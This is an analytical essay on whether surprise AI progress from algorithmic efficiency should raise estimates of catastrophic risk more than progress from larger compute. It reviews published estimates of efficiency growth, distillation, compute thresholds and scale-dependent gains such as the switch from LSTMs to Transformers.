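# AI progress from efficiency and from larger compute: what each implies for catastrophic risk

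## Two sources of AI progress and the claim about risk

AI systems improve for two broad reasons: developers train them with more computing power, and they learn to get more capability out of each unit of it. Both kinds of progress can bring dangerous capabilities closer, so people who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe (an AI-caused disaster on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control) have some reason to raise their estimates when progress is faster than forecast. There is an argument that they should raise them more when the unexpected progress came from efficiency than when it came from more computing power.

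Imagine two developers, Atlas and Thrift. The best existing model took 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, and with standard methods, reaching the next important capability would take 10²⁶. Atlas builds a cluster of chips ten times larger and runs the old method on it. Thrift keeps its old cluster and finds a method that needs a tenth of the operations. Both announce equally capable models in the same month.

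The two announcements deserve different reactions because risk depends on more than what the best model can do. To match Atlas, a rival has to pay for a cluster of the new size, plus its power and buildings. Matching Thrift takes a cluster of the old size and knowledge of the method, which is easy to copy. A government that keeps a list of large data centres would probably notice what Atlas did but could easily miss what Thrift did. On the other hand, Atlas now owns ten times as many chips, and if its engineers discover Thrift's method next year, they can use it on all of them.

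Real cases are less tidy, though some lean clearly one way. OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than the earlier GPT-4.5. It concentrated on post-training a smaller model, which means refining the model after it has learned from bulk data. Yafah Edelman and three co-authors wrote this analysis, which appears in *AI software progress*, a running list from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field. They doubted that GPT-6 would repeat this reduction.

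### The basic terms

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer performs to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. The frontier is the highest capability any developer has reached by a given date.

Two conversions lie between a developer's money and a model's ability. Hardware price performance is the number of operations that a dollar of chips buys. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer obtains per unit of training compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write these as two functions applied one after the other. If *i* is the investment in dollars, *b* the resulting budget of operations and *p* the model's performance, then

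*b* = *h*(*i*) and *p* = *a*(*b*), so *p* = *a*(*h*(*i*)),

where *h* stands for hardware price performance and *a* for algorithmic efficiency. An improvement in either function gives more performance for the same money. By performance they mean something a developer can measure directly, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. They keep the word "capabilities" for what a model can do in the world, and warn that capabilities may appear abruptly even while performance climbs smoothly.

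The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading. Anson Ho of Epoch AI argues in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that most of the measured gains may come from better training data. A developer can reach the same capability with fewer operations by filtering out junk text or by designing a better network. Efficiency here therefore covers data and training methods as well as algorithms.

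Effective compute puts the two sources on one scale: it is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since some reference date. Atlas has 10²⁶ × 1. Thrift has 10²⁵ × 10, which is the same number. The measure exists to make that equality come out, and it serves well for forecasting what models will be able to do. It is no help in deciding whether Atlas or Thrift should worry us more, because it throws away exactly the information on which the two differ. It also assumes that a new method saves the same factor at every scale, which Ho calls an oversimplification. (The phrase has a second use in recent work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies it to the amount of research labour that a fixed stock of chips can supply when AI systems do the research.)

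Inference compute is the compute a developer or user uses to run a model after training. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the number of chips needed to train a frontier model at 10,000 or 100,000, and the number needed to run it at a few. But all users together can use far more compute than the training run did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that extra compute during use can improve a system's outputs, so capability can keep growing after training ends. Atlas's cluster therefore stays useful after the training run, because the same chips can run more copies of the model or let each copy work longer on a problem.

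### Three drivers

"More compute" hides a further distinction, between paying more and paying less per operation. With it in place, growth in effective compute has three drivers:

effective compute = dollars spent × operations per dollar × efficiency gain.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists three inputs, but its three are compute, algorithms and data. The split above divides compute into the money spent on it and its price, and combines algorithms with data because both reduce the number of operations a given capability requires.

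Most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. The remaining factor of about 1.4 a year comes from cheaper operations. This roughly matches the 49% annual growth in chip performance per dollar since 2023, though the periods differ. Because these factors multiply, their shares are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where spending accounts for a little under four fifths of the growth in training compute. Efficiency gains are estimated to multiply the total several-fold again each year, with very wide error bars.

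Some of the extra spending goes on longer training runs and faster chips rather than bigger clusters. In a separate analysis of the growth in training compute, Epoch AI found that the number of chips per training run grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of runs 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Taken at face value, these figures mean that about a third of the growth came from running the machines for longer. A developer who trains for six months instead of three doubles its compute without buying more chips. An inspector could detect this by counting operations, but not by counting data centres. The example of Atlas building data centres therefore simplifies what "larger compute" has meant in practice.

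Cheaper chips are the awkward case, because they resemble Thrift's method in one respect and Atlas's cluster in another.

Like the method, they let a smaller budget go further. If the price of an operation falls tenfold, a developer with a tenth of Atlas's money can do what Atlas did. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that abundant, cheap, powerful hardware might let small or low-budget teams build a superhuman system. The benefit has been uneven, though. Epoch AI data on chip sales show that performance per dollar was almost flat from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Firms that design their own chips have had the best bargains. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered, on paper, about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Much of that gap arises because Epoch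 prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and Nvidia's at what outside customers pay, including Nvidia's margin. A small developer could not buy chips at Google's price.

Yet even a cheap chip is a physical object that someone has to make in a factory, ship and plug in. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) names four properties that make compute a good target for regulation: authorities can detect it, they can keep people from getting it, they can measure it, and its supply chain is very concentrated. One company, TSMC, made about 90% of the most advanced chips that outside customers ordered in 2020, and one company, ASML, makes the lithography machines on which TSMC depends. The paper rates compute "high" on all four properties and algorithms "low" on the first two. Lower prices do not directly change any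 of this, although cheap chips in more hands mean more places for authorities to check.

Cheaper chips and better methods also differ in how they affect rules that count operations. When chips get cheaper, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs less but produces a model about as capable as before. A legal limit at that number still catches the same models, though more developers can afford to reach it. When methods improve, a run below the limit can produce a model that used to require a run above it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats the two trends together because each reduces the hardware needed for a given capability, so inspectors must watch more of the world's compute. That reasoning is correct, but it leaves out the different effects on a limit set in FLOP.

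Like efficiency gains, cheaper chips let more people afford a capability, but what an authority can see is mostly the same as with larger compute.

### The claim, premise by premise

The argument concerns capability surprises, meaning progress faster than a stated forecast gave reason to expect. A forecaster's risk estimate should already account for the progress they expected, whichever source it came from. Atlas and Thrift may both give reason to raise the estimate, since both bring the capability sooner. The dispute is over whether Thrift gives more reason to do so.

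1. Observers can identify the source of a capability surprise, at least roughly.
2. Gains in efficiency spread capability to more developers than gains from larger compute do.
3. Gains in efficiency weaken oversight that relies on compute.
4. More developers and weaker oversight make catastrophe likelier.
5. No effect of similar size pushes the other way.

So an efficiency surprise should raise the estimate of catastrophic risk by more than an equally large compute surprise should.

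Each of these premises is plausible, but none is obvious. Premise 1 requires separating growth in compute from growth in efficiency, which is hard to do. Suppose a forecaster expects training compute to grow fivefold in a year and efficiency threefold, for a fifteenfold rise in effective compute, but the year's best model performs as though the rise had been thirtyfold. Compute may have grown tenfold with efficiency as forecast, or efficiency may have grown sixfold with compute as forecast. The model's test scores are equally consistent with both explanations, and as Ho points out, outsiders often do not know how much compute a developer used. Falling prices are a poor guide too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) attributes the decline in what users pay to run models to better hardware, better algorithms and thinner profit margins, and only better algorithms count as efficiency in the relevant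 sense.

A deeper problem with premise 1 is that the two sources may not be separate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that much of the measured efficiency gain comes from a few methods that help more as training compute grows. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model investment in compute as a cause of better algorithms. If these papers are right, some surprises that seem to come from efficiency actually come from compute.

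Premise 2 depends on what Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, the fall over time in the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability. It holds only if Thrift's method leaks or somebody else rediscovers it. A better method helps the richest developers as well as the poorest, and any defense of the premise must account for this.

Premise 3 concerns compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. Barnett describes two ways in which efficiency undermines them. Dangerous models become trainable below the threshold, so governments have to lower it, and eventually such models can be trained on clusters too small for anyone to be monitoring. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this erosion as the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based governance. Of the five premises, this one seems the hardest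 to deny in principle, though its importance depends on how much these rules reduce risk in the first place.

Premise 4 links who holds a capability to how likely a disaster is. Pilz and colleagues give the usual reason for this link, which is that as more actors become able to build a dangerous model, coordination and oversight get harder, and accidents and misuse become more likely. This is a plausible judgement about how people and institutions would behave, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the effect.

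The argument could survive in weaker form without either premise 2 or premise 3, since each independently supports premise 4, but it fails without premise 4. Without premise 1, the conclusion might still be true, but nobody could apply it because nobody would know which kind of surprise had occurred. Premise 5 is the easiest to forget. It is a comparative claim, so establishing it requires examining what Atlas did as closely as the dangers of efficiency.

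On the rival view, large compute is the more dangerous source because it concentrates power in the few organisations that can pay for it and builds up a stock of hardware that later methods can exploit all at once. Pilz and colleagues expect the leaders' faster growth in spending to widen their advantage. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) discusses a danger similar to the hardware stock, called overhang, in which compute left unused during a pause leads to very fast progress afterwards.

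## How fast efficiency improves and how this is measured

Attributing a surprise in AI progress to efficiency requires knowing how fast efficiency normally improves. Nearly all researchers who have tried to measure this find that the compute needed for a given capability falls quickly, but their central estimates range from less than twofold a year to almost sixtyfold.

Efficiency is hard to measure partly because nobody observes it directly. Researchers take the rise in capability, subtract what growth in training compute would explain, and credit the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. With this method, any errors in estimating the rise in capability or compute's contribution to it also end up in the efficiency estimate.

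### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match it. Thrift's invention has a gain of ten.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) compares two open-weight Qwen models, which anyone can download and run. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, used roughly a tenth of the training compute, and scored higher. Matching its score with the older training methods would therefore have taken at least ten times as much compute, which is an efficiency gain of at least 10×. At that pace, the gain over a full year would be 10 to the power 12/7.5, or about 40×.

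There is reason to be suspicious of such an extreme number. Scher chose two models that were both near the front in efficiency when they came out, and two models are a poor sample anyway. The newer model also reasons at length before it answers, and it writes so much more text that it costs more to run, even though it is smaller. Some of the saving in training compute is therefore offset by greater use of inference compute.

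Estimates of efficiency gains also depend on the capability chosen. Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential early image-recognition network, had fallen by a factor of 44. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* objects that such figures depend heavily on the score chosen. Early developers could reach an easy score just by adding compute, so better methods seem to have contributed little. Reaching a hard score with early methods might take an absurd amount of compute, which makes better methods seem to have contributed almost everything.

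### Following a fixed capability over time

One way to estimate the annual rate is to repeat the Qwen comparison with as many models as possible. Scher's procedure goes like this:

1. Choose a score on a broad test. Scher uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average over ten benchmarks.
2. List the models that reached that score, with their release dates and Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute.
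3. Keep the first model, and then each later one that used less compute than every model before it.
4. Plot the logarithm of compute against the date and draw the best-fitting line. Its slope gives the annual rate.
5. Do the same for other scores and combine the slopes.

For models released between 2023 and 2025, the median slope is 16× a year. Scher's weighted average across scores is 57×, hence the 60 in the title. The slopes range from about 2× to about 30,000×. The steepest is for a score that xAI's Grok 3 reached first and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about a week later, apparently with far less compute. Scher concedes that nobody made an order of magnitude of progress in that week, though the slope stays very steep without Grok 3.

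A critic in the comments suspected that the result depended on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers had used extra compute to make up for poor methods. When Scher reran the analysis without those models, the weighted average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the method was unreliable because its results were so scattered. Even so, the two made similar predictions of how far the compute needed for one particular score would fall over the next year. Scher predicted twentyfold and the critic about thirteenfold.

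This procedure measures catch-up, which is how soon others can reach a capability with less compute once somebody has reached it. Scher distinguishes this from progress at the frontier, which is how much the best models improve because of better methods. Catch-up may well be faster, since followers know that the goal is reachable and can often learn from the leader's model. The 16× figure is therefore suitable for estimating the access effect, the falling cost of a fixed capability, but not for estimating how fast better methods advance the frontier.

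### Fitting a model to compute and date

The other approach assumes a formula that connects capability, compute and time, and fits it to the data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, begin by putting 179 models on one capability scale, using their results on 38 benchmarks. They then assume that

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* its training compute, *k* the return to extra compute, and *b* the quality of the methods.

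Estimating *k* requires models that differ in compute but share a recipe. Three generations of Meta's Llama models provide twelve of these, and the average *k* is 0.168. With *k* fixed, *b* can be calculated for any model whose compute is known. Among frontier models, *b* rises by 0.297 a year. Getting the same improvement from compute alone would require multiplying compute by *e* to the power 0.297/0.168, which is about 6, so the main estimate of efficiency improvement is 6× a year.

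Because *k* is in the denominator of an exponent, small errors in *k* produce large errors in the estimated rate. Estimating *k* from Llama 2 alone gives a rate of about 4×, and from Llama 3.1 alone about 20×. Including statistical error widens the range to between 1× and 50×. Ho and colleagues also estimate *k* from every model with known compute, which lowers the rate to around 3×. They think this is too low because later models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the fit attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute.

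Whitfill and colleagues run a similar calculation on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with 50% success. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, they find that the horizon grows roughly as compute to the power 0.45. In round figures, horizons doubled about every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year, which at that exponent requires about fourteen times more effective compute each year. Actual training compute grew about fourfold a year, leaving a factor of 3.5 for better methods. Their full calculation also gives 3.5×, with a 95% interval of about 2× to 37×. They warn that two model families are too few to estimate the exponent reliably.

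For years, people quoted an efficiency gain of 3× per year, a figure from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others. According to Tadepalli, the study covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and finds that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. It covers only pre-training, the bulk learning that comes before refinement, and its data end before reasoning models appeared, so it is best read as a record of past progress.

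In February 2026, Ho gathered the main estimates for Epoch AI and added a personal one of 10× a year, which Ho said could easily change.

| Estimate | What it rests on | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 study | Statistical model, pre-training only | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%, recalculated on newer data) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Statistical model, time horizons | 3.5× | 2× to 37× (95%) |
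| Ho and colleagues | Statistical model, 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1× to 50× across Llama families |
| Scher, median | Fixed capability | 16× | 2× to 200× (80%), around an overall guess of 20× |
| Ho, 2026 | Judgement on the evidence, post-training included | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

Some newer work suggests a lower rate. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* looks at a public contest to train a small GPT-2 model as fast as possible. With data and model size held fixed, methods improved by about 1.6× a year. This estimate deliberately excludes gains from better data, so it covers only part of the total improvement.

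In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used earlier generations of models to estimate the highest benchmark scores achievable with a given amount of pre-training compute, then checked those limits against later models. The earlier limits still fit well on four of six tasks, but the limit in mathematics kept rising. This is evidence against the claim that methods get ten times better at everything each year, although scores have little room to rise on a test that models have nearly mastered.

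Tadepalli, writing in October 2026, still relies on rates near the old 3×. One of them is 3.2× a year (90% interval 1.5× to 6.8×), estimated from the falling price of running open-weight models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Tadepalli treats the similar rates for training and running models as evidence for each other. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks the match is mostly a coincidence, because the costs of training and running a model fall for different reasons. He has a point, since a small model that copies a large one can be very cheap to run even if nobody has found a cheaper way to train the large one.

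### Why the estimates disagree

The most basic problem is that outsiders know the training compute of too few models. Each of Scher's slopes rests on a handful of data points, and three of the slopes rest on just two models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. This shows only that two companies had different methods in the same summer. Ho and colleagues warn that treating it as a trend would imply that efficiency improves by a factor of 5 to the power 12, or 240 million, each year.

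Differences of that kind also undermine the 2024 study, which assumes that efficiency depends only on the date, as if every laboratory had equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains how this can bias the result. If companies with better methods train on less data, their models still do well, so the study underestimates the effect of data and attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time. This makes the estimated rate of progress too high. The estimate is too low if those companies use more data instead. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year could be estimated as 16.5% or 93%, depending on which pattern held.

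Whitfill suspects that the 2024 figure is too high. In controlled experiments, the exponent that describes how fast a model's errors shrink as its data grow is about 0.37, but the 2024 study estimates it at about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress has this exponent in its denominator, so a first-pass correction would cut the rate by a factor of nine. Applied to an entire threefold annual gain, that would leave about 13% a year. Ho calls the objection potentially devastating. Whitfill is more cautious because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and the 2024 study attributes the gap to the size of the models in its data. The Llama approach avoids much of this problem because the models in each family share a recipe, but it relies on only twelve models.

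Developers also train for the tests. The index that Scher uses gives heavy weight to tasks in which a model operates software tools, and Scher notes that hardly anyone trained models for such tasks two years earlier. Older models therefore score poorly partly because they weren't trained for these tasks. Ho would lower the estimates only slightly for this, arguing that models that improve on tests also improve to some extent at other things. The small adjustment seems fair, but its size is a guess.

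Post-training can bias the estimates in either direction. The 2024 study ignores it, and so misses improvements such as the first reasoning models, which Ho credits with a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests. Scher's figures include much of the benefit of post-training but generally leave out the compute it used, so a model with a great deal of post-training, such as Grok 4, appears to have used less compute than it did. Scher believes the missing compute is under a tenth of the total for the vast majority of models in the data. That assumption becomes less reliable as developers shift compute to post-training, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

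Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that better methods were worth about 4× a year, but Byrnes suspects that this insider's figure involves double counting. For example, a company might get 60% of the theoretical speed out of its chips, then buy many more and fall to 40% because the connections between them become a bottleneck. If its engineers bring the figure back to 60%, insiders see a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, while outsiders see only that the company has more compute. Multiplying the insiders' efficiency figure by the outsiders' compute figure counts the engineers' work twice and credits efficiency with some of the progress that came from larger compute. Byrnes admits that he has no experience of training such models and that Amodei has plenty.

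### Better data and distillation

The high estimates also have to pass a plausibility test. Ho points out that GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At 10× a year, the later model's methods should be about a million times more efficient. The two designs do differ, but they don't look a million times different. (One possible explanation, that some improvements pay off more as compute grows, belongs to the next section.)

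Data could account for a good part of the gap. Besides filtering out junk text, developers now pay experts to write material and generate more with other models. Every method described above counts the resulting compute savings as algorithmic progress, even if the network and training procedure are unchanged. Someone who wants to match such a developer needs its data, or the means to produce similar data, as well as good ideas.

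Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, distorts the figures more. Ho's example is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, BERT, for 3% of the compute. The efficiency gain is about 33-fold if one counts only DistilBERT's compute. But training DistilBERT required BERT, so a developer who had to train both would use 103% of BERT's training compute and see no gain.

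The right number depends on the question. Scher sees no principled reason to leave distilled models out of a catch-up estimate, because in practice the stronger models exist and people will use them. A follower who can query the teacher needs only 3 units of compute. Ho is concerned with the frontier, where there is no stronger model to copy. If the best model so far took 10²⁵ operations, distillation can reproduce it with less compute, but it won't produce anything better at 10²⁵. Counting only the student's compute therefore inflates the frontier rate, and it also inflates the catch-up rate for anyone who has no teacher.

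Distillation may not explain the whole trend. Ho and colleagues got 6× in their main estimate, which excluded models they knew were distilled, and 5× when they included them. If distillation were driving the result, including those models should have raised the estimate. However, developers often don't disclose whether they distilled a model, so the main estimate probably included some distilled models too.

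### The 600-fold fall in the cost of GPT-2

Byrnes works through a case in which both ends are public. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. Seven years later, a project called nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests with three hours on eight Nvidia chips, for $73. That is a fall of about 600-fold, or a halving every nine months. Byrnes suggests that it might break down roughly as follows:

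| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Software that makes fuller use of the chips | 2.5× |
| Better training data | 8× |

The four factors multiply to 600, but only the algorithms and the data count as algorithmic efficiency, because cheaper hardware and fuller use of the chips don't change how many operations the model needs. The algorithms contributed 5× and the data 8×, which together make 40×, or about 1.7× a year over seven years. Learning algorithms alone improved by less than 1.3× a year. The larger gain from data fits the tests, since GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and nanochat from a carefully prepared educational collection.

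These factors are Byrnes's guesses, which he says he did not check in detail. Some commenters thought he had given algorithms too little weight. One listed fifteen techniques in recent Chinese models that the study behind his algorithm figure had not tested. The same commenter noted that the efficiency with which large training runs use their chips has stayed within a factor of two since 2019, which would mean software optimisation contributed less than Byrnes had first claimed. He revised the post in response. The case also concerns a small, old capability, and the rate could be quite different for a frontier model. Still, it shows that a large fall in cost can include only a modest gain in efficiency, and that little of that gain may come from better algorithms.

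### What a single release can show

GPT-5 is one of the best candidates for an efficiency surprise in the public record. It probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so a larger training run probably doesn't explain its advantage. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, scores 2.65. With their average value of *k*, that difference corresponds to a 28-fold increase in compute. With the *k* from Llama 2 it corresponds to a 16-fold increase, and with the *k* from Llama 3.1, more than 100-fold. Because GPT-5 probably used less compute, the true compute-equivalent gain would be larger than these estimates.

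So it is fairly clear that efficiency improved, but not by how much. Even the first claim needs qualifying, because at that setting GPT-5 spends a lot of inference compute on each answer, which GPT-4.5 did not do, and a company needs chips for that. Ho also thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3, an earlier reasoning model, from GPT-4.5. If GPT-5 learned from GPT-4.5 too, some of the larger model's compute should count towards GPT-5's total.

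This is a favourable case, because analysts at Epoch AI were able to work out the compute from outside. The leading closed developers no longer publish these figures, and they disclose even less about post-training and synthetic data. Outsiders can often estimate an open-weight model's training compute reasonably well from its size and the amount of training data. For a new closed model, they usually have only benchmark results, the price and rumours to go on.

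The forecaster in the earlier example expected compute to grow fivefold and efficiency threefold, then saw a model that performed as though effective compute had grown thirtyfold. If the developer took the rare step of confirming that its compute grew exactly fivefold, efficiency must have improved sixfold, twice the forecast. That is well within Ho's 80% interval for an ordinary year, which runs from 2× to 50×. The forecaster therefore has good reason to revise the 3× estimate, but much less reason to think that anything unusual happened that year.

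## Why efficiency gains often depend on large compute

The forecaster in the last example multiplied growth in compute by growth in efficiency, which assumes that a method cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. If that factor instead grows with the size of the training run, last year's method will save more on a larger cluster, and some of what the forecaster records as an efficiency gain will come from the larger cluster.

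This seems to have happened with the switch to the Transformer, the most important change of method in the history of language models. It is less clear how much of the progress since then works the same way.

### Parallel and diverging curves

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next word, so lower is better. Suppose a developer trains larger and larger models with one method and plots their loss against training compute, with compute on the horizontal axis and both axes logarithmic. If the developer first subtracts the error that no model can avoid, the results fall roughly on a straight line that slopes downwards. A better method has a lower line, and the horizontal distance between the two lines is the compute-equivalent gain.

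If the lines are parallel, that distance is the same at every scale, and the gain is scale-independent. A university and a frontier company that adopt the method both save, say, half their compute. If the new line is steeper, the distance grows with compute, and the gain is scale-dependent. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that provides a 2× gain at 10¹⁵ FLOP and a 1,000× gain at 10²⁵ FLOP.

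In symbols, let the old method's loss fall as *A C*<sup>−α</sup> and the new method's as *B C*<sup>−β</sup>, where *C* is training compute. The old method needs *g* times as much compute to match the new one at *C*, and solving for *g* gives

*g* = (*A*/*B*)<sup>1/α</sup> × *C*<sup>β/α − 1</sup>.

When the exponents α and β are equal, the gain is the same at every level of compute *C*. When β is larger than α, the gain grows without limit as *C* grows, even if nobody improves the method again.

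### From the LSTM to the Transformer

The 2024 study behind the old figure of 3× a year implies a total efficiency gain of about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to find out where that gain came from.

The first experiments were ablations, in which one component of a modern model is swapped for its older version to measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. The model was a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. A newer activation function (the operation each neuron applies to its input) reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, a newer way of encoding each word's position by a factor of 1.44, and moving a stabilising step earlier in each layer by a factor of 1.87. Newer schedules for adjusting the learning rate made a difference of less than 5%.

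Even these modest gains don't multiply. When the team put four older components back at once, multiplying the losses measured separately gave a predicted efficiency loss of about 3.4×, but the actual loss was 1.33×. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T because the parts around it don't fit. Combining the gains claimed in separate papers will therefore tend to overstate the total.

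The switch to the Transformer brought a larger gain. Before 2017, most good language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. A Transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at once. At the small scale of the ablations, a modern Transformer was 6.28× as efficient as an LSTM. The team then used estimates from other studies for three further gains, 2× from a design called mixture-of-experts, 3× from better data and 1.6× from better ways of splitting text into units. Multiplied together, the four gains come to about 60×, far short of 22,000×.

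So they looked at larger scales, training Transformers and LSTMs in eight widths each, up to a Transformer with 29 million parameters, and compared the slopes. A modern Transformer and one with the 2017 components had nearly parallel lines, while the LSTM's line was clearly flatter. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 6× when the Transformer used 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26× when it used about 3 × 10¹⁶. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplied the advantage by roughly 2.6.

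The other scale-dependent change was a corrected rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and training data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that favoured bigger models. Two years later, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", which introduced the Chinchilla model, showed that the two should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan's rule was wrong partly because his team's test models were so small that details such as uncounted parameters distorted the trend. Gundlach's team used published scaling formulas to calculate how much compute the mistake wasted, instead of measuring it. The two rules give almost the same result at around 10²⁰ FLOP but diverge above that, so the mistake wasted little compute at first and much more as training runs grew.

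The first version of the paper extends both trends to the compute that frontier developers were using:

| Change | At 2023 frontier compute (1.3 × 10²² FLOP) | At 2025 frontier compute (2 × 10²³ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 725× | 846× |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | nearly 10× |
| Scale-independent changes | 2.6× | about 2.6× |
| Total | 6,930× | 21,400× |

On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up about nine tenths of the total in either year.

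What would have happened if nobody had built bigger clusters? Forethought reads the same results as implying a gain of only 155× with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, instead of 21,400×. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Most of the 155× is still the one-off switch to the Transformer, so a developer who already had Transformers and never got more compute would have seen much less. (The paper's first version also mentions a gain of just 20× at 10¹⁸. This is hard to square with the 26× that the team measured at a smaller scale, so 155× is probably the better reading.)

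Measured progress also depends on the baseline. Byrnes describes a hypothetical case in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* in which developers switch to Transformers in 2018, change nothing else and keep adding compute until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold in that time, the usual statistics would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though the algorithms did not change after 2018. Gundlach's team makes the same point with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, whose efficiency grows 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but 0% a year when measured against ordinary Transformers.

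### How far the result holds

I would trust the direction of this result much more than its size, which rests on a very long extrapolation.

The experiments stop about five orders of magnitude below the compute of the 2023 frontier, so the estimated gain there depends heavily on how fast the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. The advantage reaches nearly 6,000× at that frontier if it keeps growing 2.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, but only about 1,300× if it grows twofold. A revised version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports a measured advantage that rises from 7.9× to 29×, and lowers the estimated total gain at 2023 compute to 3,360×, with a range from 485× to 35,860× under different assumptions. The abstract on the conference page still gives 6,930×.

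Results from 2017 provide a partial check on the first part of the extrapolation. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the translation tests in the paper that introduced the Transformer. The smaller Transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train and did at least as well as a rival that took 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a gain of more than 20×. The larger one roughly matched a system that had used about 50 times as much compute. Gundlach's team extrapolates to 91× for the same year, which is the right order of magnitude but on the high side, though the rivals in those tests were not all LSTMs.

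LSTMs may also perform better at scale than these results suggest. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach's team tuned the learning rates of both with equal care, but acknowledges that a better way to scale LSTMs might exist and would narrow the gap with Transformers.

I don't think the total's close match to the 2024 study's 22,000× is much evidence that the total is right. That study's estimate may itself be far too high, for the reasons Whitfill gives. Byrnes also points out that the MIT team leaves out several changes that should have improved efficiency, such as the methods that let models handle long documents. If the included changes already explain nearly all of the gain, almost none is left for the omitted ones to explain, so some of the numbers must be wrong.

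The biggest omission is post-training. All the measurements concern pre-training, and the period under study ends in 2023, before reasoning models appeared.

### Mixture-of-experts, data and reasoning

Sanderson and colleagues sort other methods into compute-dependent and compute-independent ones, using published results and their own experiments. They trained small language models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding one method at a time. They expected compute-independent gains from layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, and from a newer position encoding. They expected the gains to be compute-dependent for sparse attention, which relates each word to only some of the earlier words, and multi-query attention, which saves memory.

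| Method | Expected type | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Newer position encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both, plus faster attention software | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |

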